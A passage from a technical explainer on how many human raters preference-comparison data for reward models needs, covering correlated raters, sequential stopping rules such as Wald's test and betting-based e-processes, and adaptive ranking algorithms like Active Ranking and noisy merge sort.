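In Hoeffding's formula, requiring all m pairs to be right replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ). The number of raters per pair rises from 24 to 39 for six pairs and to 80 for a thousand, so a stricter error tolerance increases it much more slowly than a narrower gap does. Some increase is unavoidable, since Ren and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the minimum number of comparisons needed to rank m items exactly also contains a factor of ln(m/δ). A reward model may not need every pair settled to this standard, because it also learns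 from similar pairs.

### When raters aren't independent

All these numbers assume that each comparison is a new, independent draw from the population. Disagreement between people doesn't violate this assumption. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that if m randomly drawn annotators each judge the pair once, the share of votes is an unbiased estimate of the win probability, with variance p(1 − p)/m. This holds even if each person would give the same answer every time they judged the pair.

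Repeat judgments by the same rater help less than judgments by new raters. Suppose that 75% of people reliably prefer response A, 25% reliably prefer B, and the developer buys nine comparisons. If nine raters judge once each, the majority of judgments wrongly favors B 4.9% of the time. This rises to 16% with three raters judging three times each and 25% with one rater judging nine times, because each rater's extra judgments only repeat the first.

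Most raters probably fall between this extreme and full independence. The correlation between two judgements by the same rater, ρ, follows from how often raters agree with themselves (S) and with each other (B) on the same pairs:

ρ = (S − B) / (1 − B)

Survey statisticians use this correlation to work out how many independent judgements n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

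If raters agree with each other 68% of the time and with themselves 80% of the time, ρ is 0.375. Nine judgements by one person are then worth 2.25 independent ones, and more repeats can never raise that above 1/ρ, or about 2.7. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this effect in language models that judged the same answers repeatedly. Ten ratings by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were least correlated, ten were worth 1.81 independent ratings and twenty were worth only 1.89.

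Asking the same person to repeat a comparison is useful when that person's preference is the target, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants judged answers to their own questions. If every pair were equally close, the 68% self-agreement found there would correspond to each participant picking the response they usually prefer with probability 0.8. Asking three times and taking the majority would then reduce the error from 20% to about 10%, provided the participants didn't just remember their earlier choices.

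Different people's judgments can also be correlated, because the raters share instructions, an employer or working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. At p = 0.60, a majority vote would then be wrong roughly 8% of the time, whereas 67 independent raters would be wrong 5% of the time. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

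*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli estimates that the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and that ten human labels were worth four to six. The human estimate is weak evidence about shared biases because Kohli drew the labels independently from the recorded votes on each item, so the correlation can come only from some items being harder than others.

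Correlation makes a panel less precise, but a bias that most raters share can lead the majority to choose the worse response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If 20% of comparisons come from such raters and the shift is 15 percentage points, the overall win probability moves by three points. A response that 52% of people would normally prefer then gets 49% of the votes, and a larger panel is more likely to choose the worse response. The stress effect is still a hypothesis, but any shared habit, such as favouring confident answers, would work the same way.

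*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers who scored the same 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 under the same instructions. For coherence, the average scores had a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers (1 would mean no random error), yet the correlation between the two panels was only 0.04. The experts had seen one another's scores before their second round, which may explain some of the difference. Random error explains very little of it. By the standard formulas, fifty crowdworkers would have a reliability of 0.98, but their correlation with the experts would rise only from 0.040 to about 0.043. A developer who hired only one of these panels would see consistent scores and no sign of a problem. Having a second, separately recruited panel judge some of the same pairs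 would reveal the difference, but it wouldn't show which panel to believe.

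## When can raters stop judging a pair?

With a fixed panel, a developer who plans for a win probability of 0.60 hires 67 raters, and all 67 judge every pair, even one where the first 15 choose the same response. With sequential collection, the developer looks at the votes after each comparison and decides whether to ask another rater, so close pairs get more raters than easy ones. But because the votes determine when to stop as well as which response wins, a lucky run of votes for the worse response can end collection while that response is ahead.

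### Repeated looks at the votes

An obvious rule is to compute an ordinary 95% confidence interval for p after every comparison and stop once it excludes one half. Suppose the two responses are exactly tied, so that any declared winner is a false alarm. The exact binomial interval first excludes one half when the vote is 6–0, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. The next chance comes at 8–1. The one dissenting vote must then be among the first six, because otherwise the rule would already have stopped at 6–0. That leaves six sequences for each response out of 512 possible ones, which adds 2.3%. Continuing in this way up to 20 comparisons gives:

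| Vote at which the rule stops | Chance of stopping there | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8–1 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 10–2 | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| 12–3 | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| 13–4 | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| 15–5 | 0.9% | 10.7% |

If two responses are tied, checking once after 20 comparisons would produce a false winner 4.1% of the time. Checking after every comparison raises this to 10.7% by the 20th, and the rate keeps growing with more comparisons. After t comparisons of a tied pair, the lead is typically about √t votes, but by the law of the iterated logarithm it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √t. A developer who keeps checking will therefore always find a winner eventually. If one response is very slightly better, that winner is the worse response almost half the time.

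Statisticians have known about the problem since the 1940s, and Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, but it persists. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

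### A bound that holds at every look

A confidence bound is anytime-valid if its error guarantee holds however often the developer looks and whenever collection stops. Hoeffding's inequality provides a starting point. Let p̂ be the share of votes for the first response after t comparisons. At any one t fixed in advance,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ b) ≤ 2 exp(−2tb²)

To cover every t at once, the developer can divide the error tolerance δ among all possible looks and apply the union bound. The portions must add up to no more than δ even if collection never ends. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, a suitable portion for look t is 6δ/(π²t²). Setting the right-hand side above equal to this portion and solving for b gives

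b = √( ln(π²t²/(3δ)) / (2t) )

Ren and colleagues use this bound for single pairs in their ranking algorithm. The developer stops when p̂ is more than b away from one half. The developer can choose wrongly only if p̂ differs from p by more than b at some look, which happens with probability at most δ.

This division is wasteful, because the votes after 1,000 comparisons and after 1,001 are almost the same and hardly need separate portions. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, divide time into epochs that grow geometrically, such as 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8 comparisons, and give each epoch one portion. Within an epoch, a single straight-line limit on the lead covers every look. After t comparisons only about log₂ t epochs have begun, so the portions shrink much more slowly. The width depends on the logarithm of the portion,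 which now grows like log log t instead of log t. For votes scored 0 or 1, their formula becomes

p̂ ± 0.85 √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / t )

At δ = 5%, the three kinds of interval extend this far on each side of p̂ (the ordinary one for p near one half):

| Comparisons | Ordinary interval, one look | Tolerance divided by look | Tolerance divided by epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.259 | 0.200 |
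| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.021 |

The epoch version is a little over twice as wide as the ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues recommend it only when a simple formula is essential, and offer a numerical version that stays within a factor of two. *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation* (Duchi, 2024) shows that intervals that must hold at all times have to be wider than fixed-sample ones by a factor of order √(log log t).

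In practice log log t barely grows, but offsetting a doubled interval width takes about four times as many votes. At p = 0.60 the epoch interval typically excludes one half after roughly 400 comparisons, six times as many as the fixed panel of 67. Even when the raters are unanimous, it takes 15 of them to exclude one half. In return, the developer gets a guarantee that covers every possible gap, whereas 67 raters suffice only if the gap is at least 0.10.

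### Stopping at a fixed lead

A much cheaper rule is to stop when one response leads by k votes. It comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose the developer knows that the better response wins each vote with probability p, but not whether that response is A or B. A vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is better by φ = p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by φ. Starting from even odds, a lead of k votes for A puts the odds at φ^k, regardless of the total number of votes. Wald's test stops when the odds reach a set threshold in either direction, so here it stops at a set lead.

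The error follows from a symmetry. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the worse response k ahead and swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the better response k ahead and is φ^k times as probable. Correct endings are therefore φ^k times as likely as wrong ones overall, so

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + φ^k)

The average length follows too. Each comparison moves the lead towards the better response by 2p − 1 votes on average, and the average final lead is k(1 − 2P(wrong)), so

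average comparisons = k(1 − 2P(wrong)) / (2p − 1)

At p = 0.75, φ is 3. Stopping at a lead of three gives an error rate of 1/28, or 3.6%, and takes 5.6 comparisons on average. A fixed panel of nine has a slightly higher error rate. At p = 0.60, stopping at a lead of eight gives an error rate of 3.8% and takes 37 comparisons on average, compared with 67 for a fixed panel. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that when p is known, no other test with the same error rates takes fewer comparisons on average.

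The saving is an average across pairs. If raters stop at a lead of three and p = 0.75, 44% of pairs finish after three comparisons, but one in ten needs more than nine. The larger problem is that k depends on a gap the developer doesn't know.

| Win probability | Lead of 3: error | Lead of 3: average | Lead of 8: error | Lead of 8: average | Fixed panel for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1% | 3.7 | under 0.01% | 10 | 3 |
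| 0.75 | 3.6% | 5.6 | 0.02% | 16 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 23% | 8.1 | 3.8% | 37 | 67 |
| 0.55 | 35% | 8.8 | 17% | 53 | 269 |

Stopping once one response leads by three votes is reliable for easy pairs but not for close ones, and it's hard to tell from one pair's votes which kind it is. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, report that users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowdwork, criticised the rule of stopping at a fixed lead because a 7–2 vote and a 6–1 vote have the same lead but don't inspire the same confidence. The marketplace eventually dropped the rule from its standard options.

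The objection is right only if p is unknown, because two dissenters in nine then suggest a closer pair than one in seven. If p is known, both votes give odds of φ⁵. For a developer who initially considers every value of p equally likely, the chance that the leader is actually worse is 3.5% after 6–1 and 5.5% after 7–2. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis propose a calculation of this kind, with a prior distribution for p based on what the developer expects from the raters.

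Like the fixed-panel calculations, these formulas assume independent votes. They also require that raters can't see earlier votes and that p stays constant during collection. The last condition matters more with early stopping, because if the first raters online all work for the same contractor, a lead of three may reflect only that contractor's preferences. Raters don't have to vote one at a time. If the target lead is eight and the current lead is three, at least five more votes are needed, so five raters can judge the pair at once.

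Stopping at a lead also distorts the vote shares. At p = 0.75 with a lead of three, many pairs end at 3–0, and the average recorded share for the better response is 0.82. A developer who treats each pair's share as an estimate of its win probability would overestimate how much raters agree. If the developer instead adds up the votes over many such pairs, a pair with nine votes counts three times as much as one with three, and the overall share returns to 0.75.

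### Testing by betting

Another family of methods tracks the evidence as imaginary money. Ramdas and colleagues describe a game in which a sceptic bets against a claim, here the claim that response A is no better than B (p ≤ 1/2). The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each comparison, chooses a stake λ between 0 and 2 using only the earlier votes. A vote for A multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ/2, and a vote for B multiplies it by 1 − λ/2.

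The average multiplier is 1 if p is one half and below 1 if p is lower, so no betting strategy makes money on average if the claim is true. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the claim is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A developer who tolerates a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim can therefore reject it once the wealth reaches 20. Statisticians call such an account an e-process, which means that, if the claim is true, the expected wealth is at most 1 no matter when the game stops.

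Either response could be better, so the developer needs two accounts, one betting on A and the other on B, and stops when either reaches 1/δ. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) define their test for one pair this way in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*. The account betting on A tests the claim that A is no better than B, and the other tests the claim that B is no better than A. Unless the responses are exactly tied, only one of these claims is true, so the probability of choosing the worse response is at most δ. If they are exactly tied, both claims are true, and a threshold of 2/δ keeps the probability of declaring any winner within δ.

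Take a stake of λ = 1, so that each account grows by half when it wins and loses half when it loses. Suppose the third rater prefers B and all the others prefer A:

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Account betting on A | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
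| Account betting on B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The balance of the account betting on A passes 20 at the eleventh comparison, so raters can stop there. On the same votes, stopping at a lead of three would have ended collection after five comparisons, and repeatedly checking the ordinary interval would have ended it after nine. The epoch interval would have required nineteen comparisons, if raters had kept voting for A.

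The stake determines how fast wealth grows. When p = 0.75, the best constant stake is λ = 1, and the account then needs between 23 and 26 comparisons on average. The lead rule needs only 5.6, but it is faster because it assumes that the gap is 0.25. At p = 0.60, a stake of 1 is too large, and the wealth tends to shrink even though A is better. The best stake there is 0.4, which takes about 150 comparisons. With a stake of 2, a single vote for B reduces the account to zero, and it stays there regardless of later votes.

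Ramdas and colleagues describe two ways to choose stakes when p is unknown. One estimates p from the votes so far and uses the estimate to set the next stake. The other splits the initial wealth among many stakes, and the best of them eventually dominates the total. Both preserve the guarantee because every stake is set before the vote it applies to. The developer can also stop when the budget runs out, or hire more raters a month later and continue from the same wealth. Wald's test doesn't allow this, since its error calculation depends on a stopping rule chosen in advance.

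This flexibility has little value to a developer who has already fixed the largest panel they will pay for. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) points out that e-processes often lose substantial power in that setting, and proposes tracking what the full sample would decide instead. In the simplest case, with a maximum of nine raters, collection can end as soon as one response has five votes, because the remaining raters can't change the majority. At p = 0.75, this takes 6.5 comparisons on average. With a maximum of 67 raters at p = 0.60, stopping once the majority is settled saves about a sixth of the comparisons.

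### Near-ties and the indifference margin

Anytime-valid rules can take a very long time to stop when a pair is tied or almost tied. On an exact tie, a rule with at most a 5% chance of declaring a winner runs forever at least 95% of the time. At p = 0.51, where the choice hardly matters, the epoch interval still needs about 45,000 comparisons to pick a winner, which cost $22,500 at $0.50 each.

The usual remedy is an indifference margin, ε, which is the smallest gap the developer cares about. Ren and colleagues combine it with a cap. Their procedure compares the pair repeatedly and stops early if the anytime-valid bound excludes one half. Otherwise it stops after

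ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

comparisons and returns the response with more votes. Half of the tolerance covers a wrong early stop and the other half a wrong majority at the cap. If the gap is at least ε, the answer is right with probability 1 − δ or more. If the gap is smaller, the procedure promises only to do no worse than a coin toss. At δ = 5%, the cap is 185 comparisons for a margin of 0.10 and 738 for a margin of 0.05.

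The raters need not be equally good. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, draw a rater at random for each comparison and show that the same procedure works as if one rater with the group's average gap had made them all.

Ren and colleagues designed this procedure as one step in ranking many items, and it is a poor choice for a single pair. At p = 0.60 it almost never stops early, so it uses nearly all 185 comparisons, while a fixed panel of 67 meets the same 5% tolerance for every gap of 0.10 or more.

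The margin is more useful in combination with the lead rule, because it removes the need to know the gap. The developer chooses k for the smallest gap that matters:

k ≥ ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln((1/2 + ε)/(1/2 − ε))

For ε = 0.10 and δ = 5%, this gives a lead of eight. The error is then at most 3.8% for every gap of 0.10 or more, and easier pairs finish sooner. Near-ties also finish, since the average number of comparisons is highest for an exact tie, at k² = 64. The winner of a near-tie is close to arbitrary, so a developer might record the votes or a tie instead.

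In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) use a required lead that changes as answers come in. Their rule stops after t answers if the lead is at least C√t − εt, where C sets how cautious the rule is and ε is measured as the difference between the two answers' probabilities, which is twice the gap. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, the required lead rises to five votes at 25 answers, then falls to zero at 100. A task with no clear winner by then is probably too close to be worth paying for more answers.

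The team collected 250,000 answers to 2,700 tasks from Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. The difficulty of these tasks was spread almost evenly over a wide range, which is a good reason not to tune a rule to one assumed gap. In a separate test on a public dataset of 800 language questions with ten answers each, the rule needed about six answers per question to match the roughly 11% error rate of using all ten. In the team's simulations, a margin of 0.2 to 0.3, corresponding to a gap of 0.10 to 0.15, worked better than no margin. The error guarantee doesn't cover these experiments because they kept C constant, while the proof requires C to grow slowly with t.

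### Predicting which votes are redundant

The rules so far use only the votes on the pair. In *Minority Reports*, Liao and colleagues also used the platform's information about each worker and image to decide which planned labels to cancel. They had a professional annotation company relabel images from two driving datasets. For the larger dataset, 94 annotators gave about 1.04 million answers over six days to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is a human being. Each question received five to twelve answers, and only 4.2% of all answers disagreed with the majority.

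The team then replayed the recorded answers from this larger dataset to simulate a platform that could cancel planned answers. The simulated platform kept every answer for the first 36 hours. After that, a statistical model estimated each planned answer's chance of being in the minority, based on the worker, the image and the type of question. The platform cancelled an answer only if its estimated risk was high, the question already had at least three answers, and fewer than 20% of those were in the minority. Refitting the model every hour produced the 35% saving, which amounted to about 92 hours of work. Refitting it once a day removed only about 13% of the answers.

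The cuts affected some workers more than others. At the 35% level, 68 of the 87 workers in the simulation lost some work, and nine lost more than half.

It is harder to tell how much of the saving depends on the prediction model. Liao and colleagues' policy clearly beat cancelling answers at random, but they did not compare it with a stopping rule. If every question had the average agreement rate of 95.8%, stopping once one option led by three votes would take about 3.3 answers per question. The dataset has about 5.3, so this rule would save 38% without any model of the workers. Harder questions would need more answers, which would reduce the saving somewhat, but most of the redundancy probably came from asking five or more people questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

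## How can an adaptive schedule put a whole set of responses in order?

When a prompt has more than two responses, the developer also has to choose which pair raters see next. With an adaptive schedule, the developer uses the results so far to choose the next pair and to decide when to stop. How many comparisons this saves depends on whether the developer needs the best response, the top k, a few rough groups or the full ranking.

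### Four responses and one close pair

Suppose responses A, B, C and D have Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 1, 0.2 and 0. The developer doesn't know the scores and wants the full order with an error tolerance of 5%. One option is merge sort, a standard method that sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the best item left in each. With four responses it never needs more than five of the six pairs, so by the union bound a tolerance of 1% per pair keeps the total within 5%. If the developer can assume that no two scores are closer than 0.2, raters can stop judging a pair once one response leads by 23 votes. Starting from the halves {A, C} and {B, D}, the sort runs as follows:

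| Step | Pair | Score difference | Win probability | Average comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | 2.8 | 0.94 | 26 |
| 2 | B and D | 1.0 | 0.73 | 50 |
| 3 | A and B | 2.0 | 0.88 | 30 |
| 4 | B and C | 0.8 | 0.69 | 61 |
| 5 | C and D | 0.2 | 0.55 | 226 |

Finding the full order takes 393 comparisons on average, or about $196 at $0.50 each, and 58% of them go to C and D, the closest pair. With fixed panels, the developer would have to make every panel large enough for that pair. The same guarantee would then take roughly 570 raters on each of the six pairs, or about 3,400 comparisons.

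After step 3 and 106 comparisons, the developer knows that A is the best response. After step 4 and 167 comparisons, B is certain to be second. Finding the top three would take all 393 comparisons, because the cut then falls between C and D. The number of comparisons needed for a top-k list therefore depends less on k than on how close the responses on either side of the cut are.

The way the sort first splits the responses into halves also affects how many comparisons it takes to find the best one. If the sort had begun with {A, B} and {C, D}, raters would have spent 226 comparisons on the two worst responses early on, and finding the best one would have taken 282 instead of 106.

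### Active Ranking

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, avoid this problem by having raters compare each item with random opponents. Their algorithm, Active Ranking, orders items by Borda score, which is the probability that an item beats an opponent drawn at random from the others. For n items, the Borda score of item i is

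τᵢ = (sum of P(i beats j) over all other items j) / (n − 1)

In the example, A beats B, C and D with probabilities 0.88, 0.94 and 0.95, so its Borda score is 0.925. The scores of B, C and D are 0.513, 0.306 and 0.256.

The developer first specifies the groups to find, such as the top k and the rest, or n groups of one for a full ranking. In each round t, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It asks a rater to compare each item that has no final place with an opponent drawn at random from all the other items, including those already placed.
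2. It updates each item's share of wins and sorts the unplaced items by that share.
3. It computes a margin of 4√( ln(125n ln(1.12t)/δ) / t ), which shrinks as t grows.
4. It places an item in a group, and stops sampling it, once the item's share of wins is more than the margin away from the nearest items in the groups above and below.

The algorithm stops when every item has a place. The margin is anytime-valid and covers all n items at once, so the probability of any wrong placement is at most δ. The proof assumes that comparisons are independent, and its only assumption about the win probabilities is that items on opposite sides of a group boundary have different Borda scores.

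If dᵢ is the distance from item i's Borda score to the nearest score in a neighbouring group, the number of comparisons is at most a constant times

ln(n/δ) × Σ ln(2 ln(2/dᵢ)) / dᵢ²

The double logarithm changes little, so the sum of 1/dᵢ² largely determines the number of comparisons needed. For a full ranking of the four responses, that sum is 822. A contributes 6, B contributes 23, and C and D contribute 397 each, so 96% of the comparisons again go to the two closest responses. If the developer needs only the best response, C and D drop out early and the sum falls to 17.

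These sums show only the relative numbers of comparisons, and the actual numbers are much larger. The full order would take about 150,000 comparisons with the constants in the proof, or about 6,200 with the smaller constants that Heckel and colleagues used in simulations. Both are far more than the 393 for merge sort, partly because the fixed lead relied on knowing the smallest score difference, which Active Ranking doesn't require. Random opponents also give less direct evidence, since only a third of C's comparisons are against D. Even with equally efficient stopping, telling C from D through random opponents takes about three times as many comparisons as comparing them directly.

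### What the Bradley–Terry model saves

Active Ranking doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, even when the model is true. Heckel and colleagues prove that knowing the model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that the win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The reduction is limited even though, under the model, a single score determines all of an item's win probabilities, so C's results against A and B also help to place it relative to D.

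If C's score rises by a small amount ε, its win probability against any opponent rises by at most ε/4. A comparison with any opponent is therefore only weak evidence about C's exact score, and the evidence is proportional to ε². Placing C relative to a neighbour at distance ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, whoever the opponents are. The resulting minimum for any algorithm that knows the model is

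c × ln(1/(2δ)) × Σ 1/dᵢ²

where c is 0.164 if all win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they lie between 1/4 and 3/4.

The constant shrinks towards zero as win probabilities approach 0 or 1, and the model can then save many comparisons. If the better item always wins, sorting finds the best of n items in on the order of n ln n comparisons, while Active Ranking takes on the order of n² ln n, a hundredfold difference for 100 items. In simulations with ten items, two algorithms that rely on properties of the Bradley–Terry model needed fewer comparisons than Active Ranking only when the largest win probability was very close to 1. With some of the win probabilities replaced by random numbers, these two algorithms often returned the wrong item, whereas Active Ranking remained accurate.

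When people compare responses of similar quality, a ranking algorithm gains little from using the model and becomes more fragile. However, the theorem assumes that nothing is known about the items except their labels. A reward model also reads the text of each response, so it needs fewer comparisons when responses are similar, and the theorem doesn't cover that reduction.

### When Borda order and majority order differ

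Suppose A is a rhyming answer that 55% of raters prefer to any plain answer and the other 45% like least. B is a good plain answer, and C is a plain answer with a mistake.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B wins | 45% | – | 95% | 0.70 |
| C wins | 45% | 5% | – | 0.25 |

A beats B and C by a majority, and B beats C, so the majority order is A, B, C. The Borda order is B, A, C, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. If the developer removes C, A moves to first place in the Borda order too. The Borda order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the set.

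The two orders agree under strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies it, so the four responses in the first example have the same order either way. The example with the rhyming answer violates it, because A beats C only 55% of the time while B beats C 95% of the time. That example still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

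### Recovering the majority order

Ren and colleagues try to recover the majority order and assume only independent comparisons and weak stochastic transitivity. Their algorithm keeps a sorted list and inserts one new item at a time by binary search, comparing it with the middle item, then with the middle of the half where it seems to belong, and so on.

When judgements are noisy, one wrong result early in the search would put the item in the wrong half. So at each later step, the algorithm checks the item against both ends of the current interval and goes back a step if the item falls outside them. Once the search reaches a slot, further checks raise or lower a counter, and the algorithm inserts the item only when the counter is high enough.

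The number of raters needed for each check depends on the gap, which is unknown. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 1/4 and tries to insert the item. If that estimate is too large, the attempt will, with high probability, either find the right slot or return "unsure". After an "unsure", the algorithm halves the estimate and tries again.

Let Δᵢ be the smallest gap between item i and any other item. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns the exact ranking after at most a constant times

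Σ Δᵢ⁻² ( ln ln(1/Δᵢ) + ln(n/δ) )

comparisons, where the sum runs over all n items. Here ln(n/δ) is the cost of placing all n items correctly, and ln ln(1/Δᵢ) is the cost of not knowing the gaps. For the four responses, Δᵢ is 0.38 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.05 for C and D, so C and D account for 96% of the sum of Δᵢ⁻².

Ren and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for any algorithm that works without prior knowledge of the gaps. It applies if the error tolerance is small relative to the number of items or if the gaps aren't too unequal. The lower bound depends only on each item's gaps to its neighbours in the ranking. Under strong stochastic transitivity, an item's closest opponent is always a neighbour, so the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a constant factor.

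Without that condition, the upper and lower bounds can be far apart. The answer with a mistake, C, has one neighbour, B, and the gap between them is 0.45. But the gap between C and A is only 0.05, and the upper bound uses that smaller gap to calculate how many comparisons C needs. Ren and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra comparisons.

Ordering by majorities can take far fewer comparisons than ordering by Borda scores, even when the two orders are the same. Ren and colleagues consider the case where the better item in every pair wins with the same probability. With 100 items and a probability of 0.6, every gap Δᵢ is 0.1, but neighbouring Borda scores differ by only 0.002. The sum of Δᵢ⁻² is 10,000, while the corresponding sum for Borda scores is about 24.5 million. In simulations with gaps of about 0.1 between neighbours, their algorithm needed far fewer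 comparisons than Active Ranking and several other methods. These simulations suit the algorithm because the gap between neighbours doesn't shrink as the number of items grows.

### Sorting with a noisy comparison

Any sorting algorithm can rank items if a statistical test replaces each comparison. The algorithm selects a pair, raters judge it until the test stops, and the algorithm treats the declared winner as correct. For 100 responses, merge sort selects at most 573 of the 4,950 pairs. Dividing a 5% error tolerance equally among the tests would leave each with about 0.009%. This is practical because the number of judgments a test needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is that test's error tolerance.

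Asking for only one judgement per pair requires fewer judgements, but makes the ranking more vulnerable to errors. *Adaptive Sampling for Coarse Ranking* (Katariya, Jain and colleagues, 2018) shows this for quicksort, which picks a random item as a pivot, divides the others into those that beat it and those that lose to it, and sorts each part separately. No later comparison can move an item out of the wrong part. If there are 100 items and each judgement has a 10% chance of being wrong, about ten items end up in the wrong part in the first round. By the paper's estimate, each of them is then out of order with about 50 others on average.

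In November 2026, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues at Google combined sorting with the anytime-valid betting test described in the previous section. Their algorithm ranks language models rather than single responses. To compare two models, it chooses a prompt, generates a response from each model and asks a person which is better. It repeats this with more prompts until one of the pair's two betting accounts reaches its threshold, then passes the winner to merge sort or quicksort.

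The algorithm also tries to choose prompts that reveal the winner quickly. Suppose raters prefer the first model's answer with probability 0.9 on one prompt and 0.6 on another, and the two prompts count equally, giving it an overall win rate of 0.75. To gather evidence in that model's favour most efficiently, the algorithm would choose the first prompt 58% of the time. To avoid biasing the result, it multiplies both accounts by a correction after each vote, which here is 0.86 for a vote on the first prompt and 1.20 for a vote on the second. Choosing prompts this way would save about 9% of the comparisons if the probabilities were known exactly.

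In practice, a language model has to predict the probabilities from the text of the prompts and the earlier votes. Bad predictions can slow the test down but don't affect its error guarantee. On three datasets, choosing prompts this way took fewer comparisons than choosing them randomly in 57% to 59% of trials, a modest advantage. Choosing the prompts on which raters seemed most divided did worse than random choice, as one would expect, because evenly split votes provide weak evidence.

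A larger saving came from dividing the total error tolerance unequally among pairs. Reducing the tolerance for one pair from 5% to 0.5% adds about 460 comparisons if the win rate is 0.55, but only about seven if it is 0.88. The algorithm therefore gives close pairs a larger share, and swapping two nearly equal models also does little harm. It bases the division on estimates from a small pilot sample. With quicksort, the unequal division used 27% to 41% fewer votes than equal tolerances.

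The team tested the algorithm by replaying recorded votes. Agreement in the table is the average share of a pair's votes that match the ranking. A random ranking would score 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Google quicksort: votes used | Google quicksort: agreement | Active Ranking: votes used | Active Ranking: agreement | Bradley–Terry on all votes: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 72.9% | 59.8% | 62.6% |
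| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 51.8% | 57.4% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 64.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |

Quicksort used about 7% to 22% of the votes and came within 1.6 percentage points of a Bradley–Terry ranking based on all of them. The merge sort version used similar shares. But these percentages depend on the size of the datasets. If a dataset contains ten times as many votes as necessary, a good stopping rule will use about a tenth of them. The comparison between algorithms is more informative, and sorting performed far better in it.

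The guarantee covers only errors in the tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns the order that the same sorting method would produce if every requested pair were decided correctly. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, merge sort and quicksort may produce different orders even when every test is correct, and the team found cycles in its data.

One important advantage of ranking models over ranking single responses is that the developer can always compare two models on another prompt, which gives new responses to judge. With four fixed responses to one prompt, the developer can only ask more raters about the same texts. Sorting and the unequal error budget would still apply in that case, but there would be no prompts to choose.

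### The best, the top k, rough groups or the full order

A full ranking is usually the most expensive choice because every item has to be separated from its neighbours. Take 100 items with evenly spaced Borda scores. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas for the algorithms in this section give these relative costs:

| Required ordering | Cost relative to the full ranking |
|---|---|
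| Full ranking | 100% |
| Five groups of 20, in order | 12% |
| Exact top ten | 3.2% |
| The best item | 2.6% |
| Top ten with at most one wrong item | 0.9% |
| Top ten with at most two wrong items | 0.5% |

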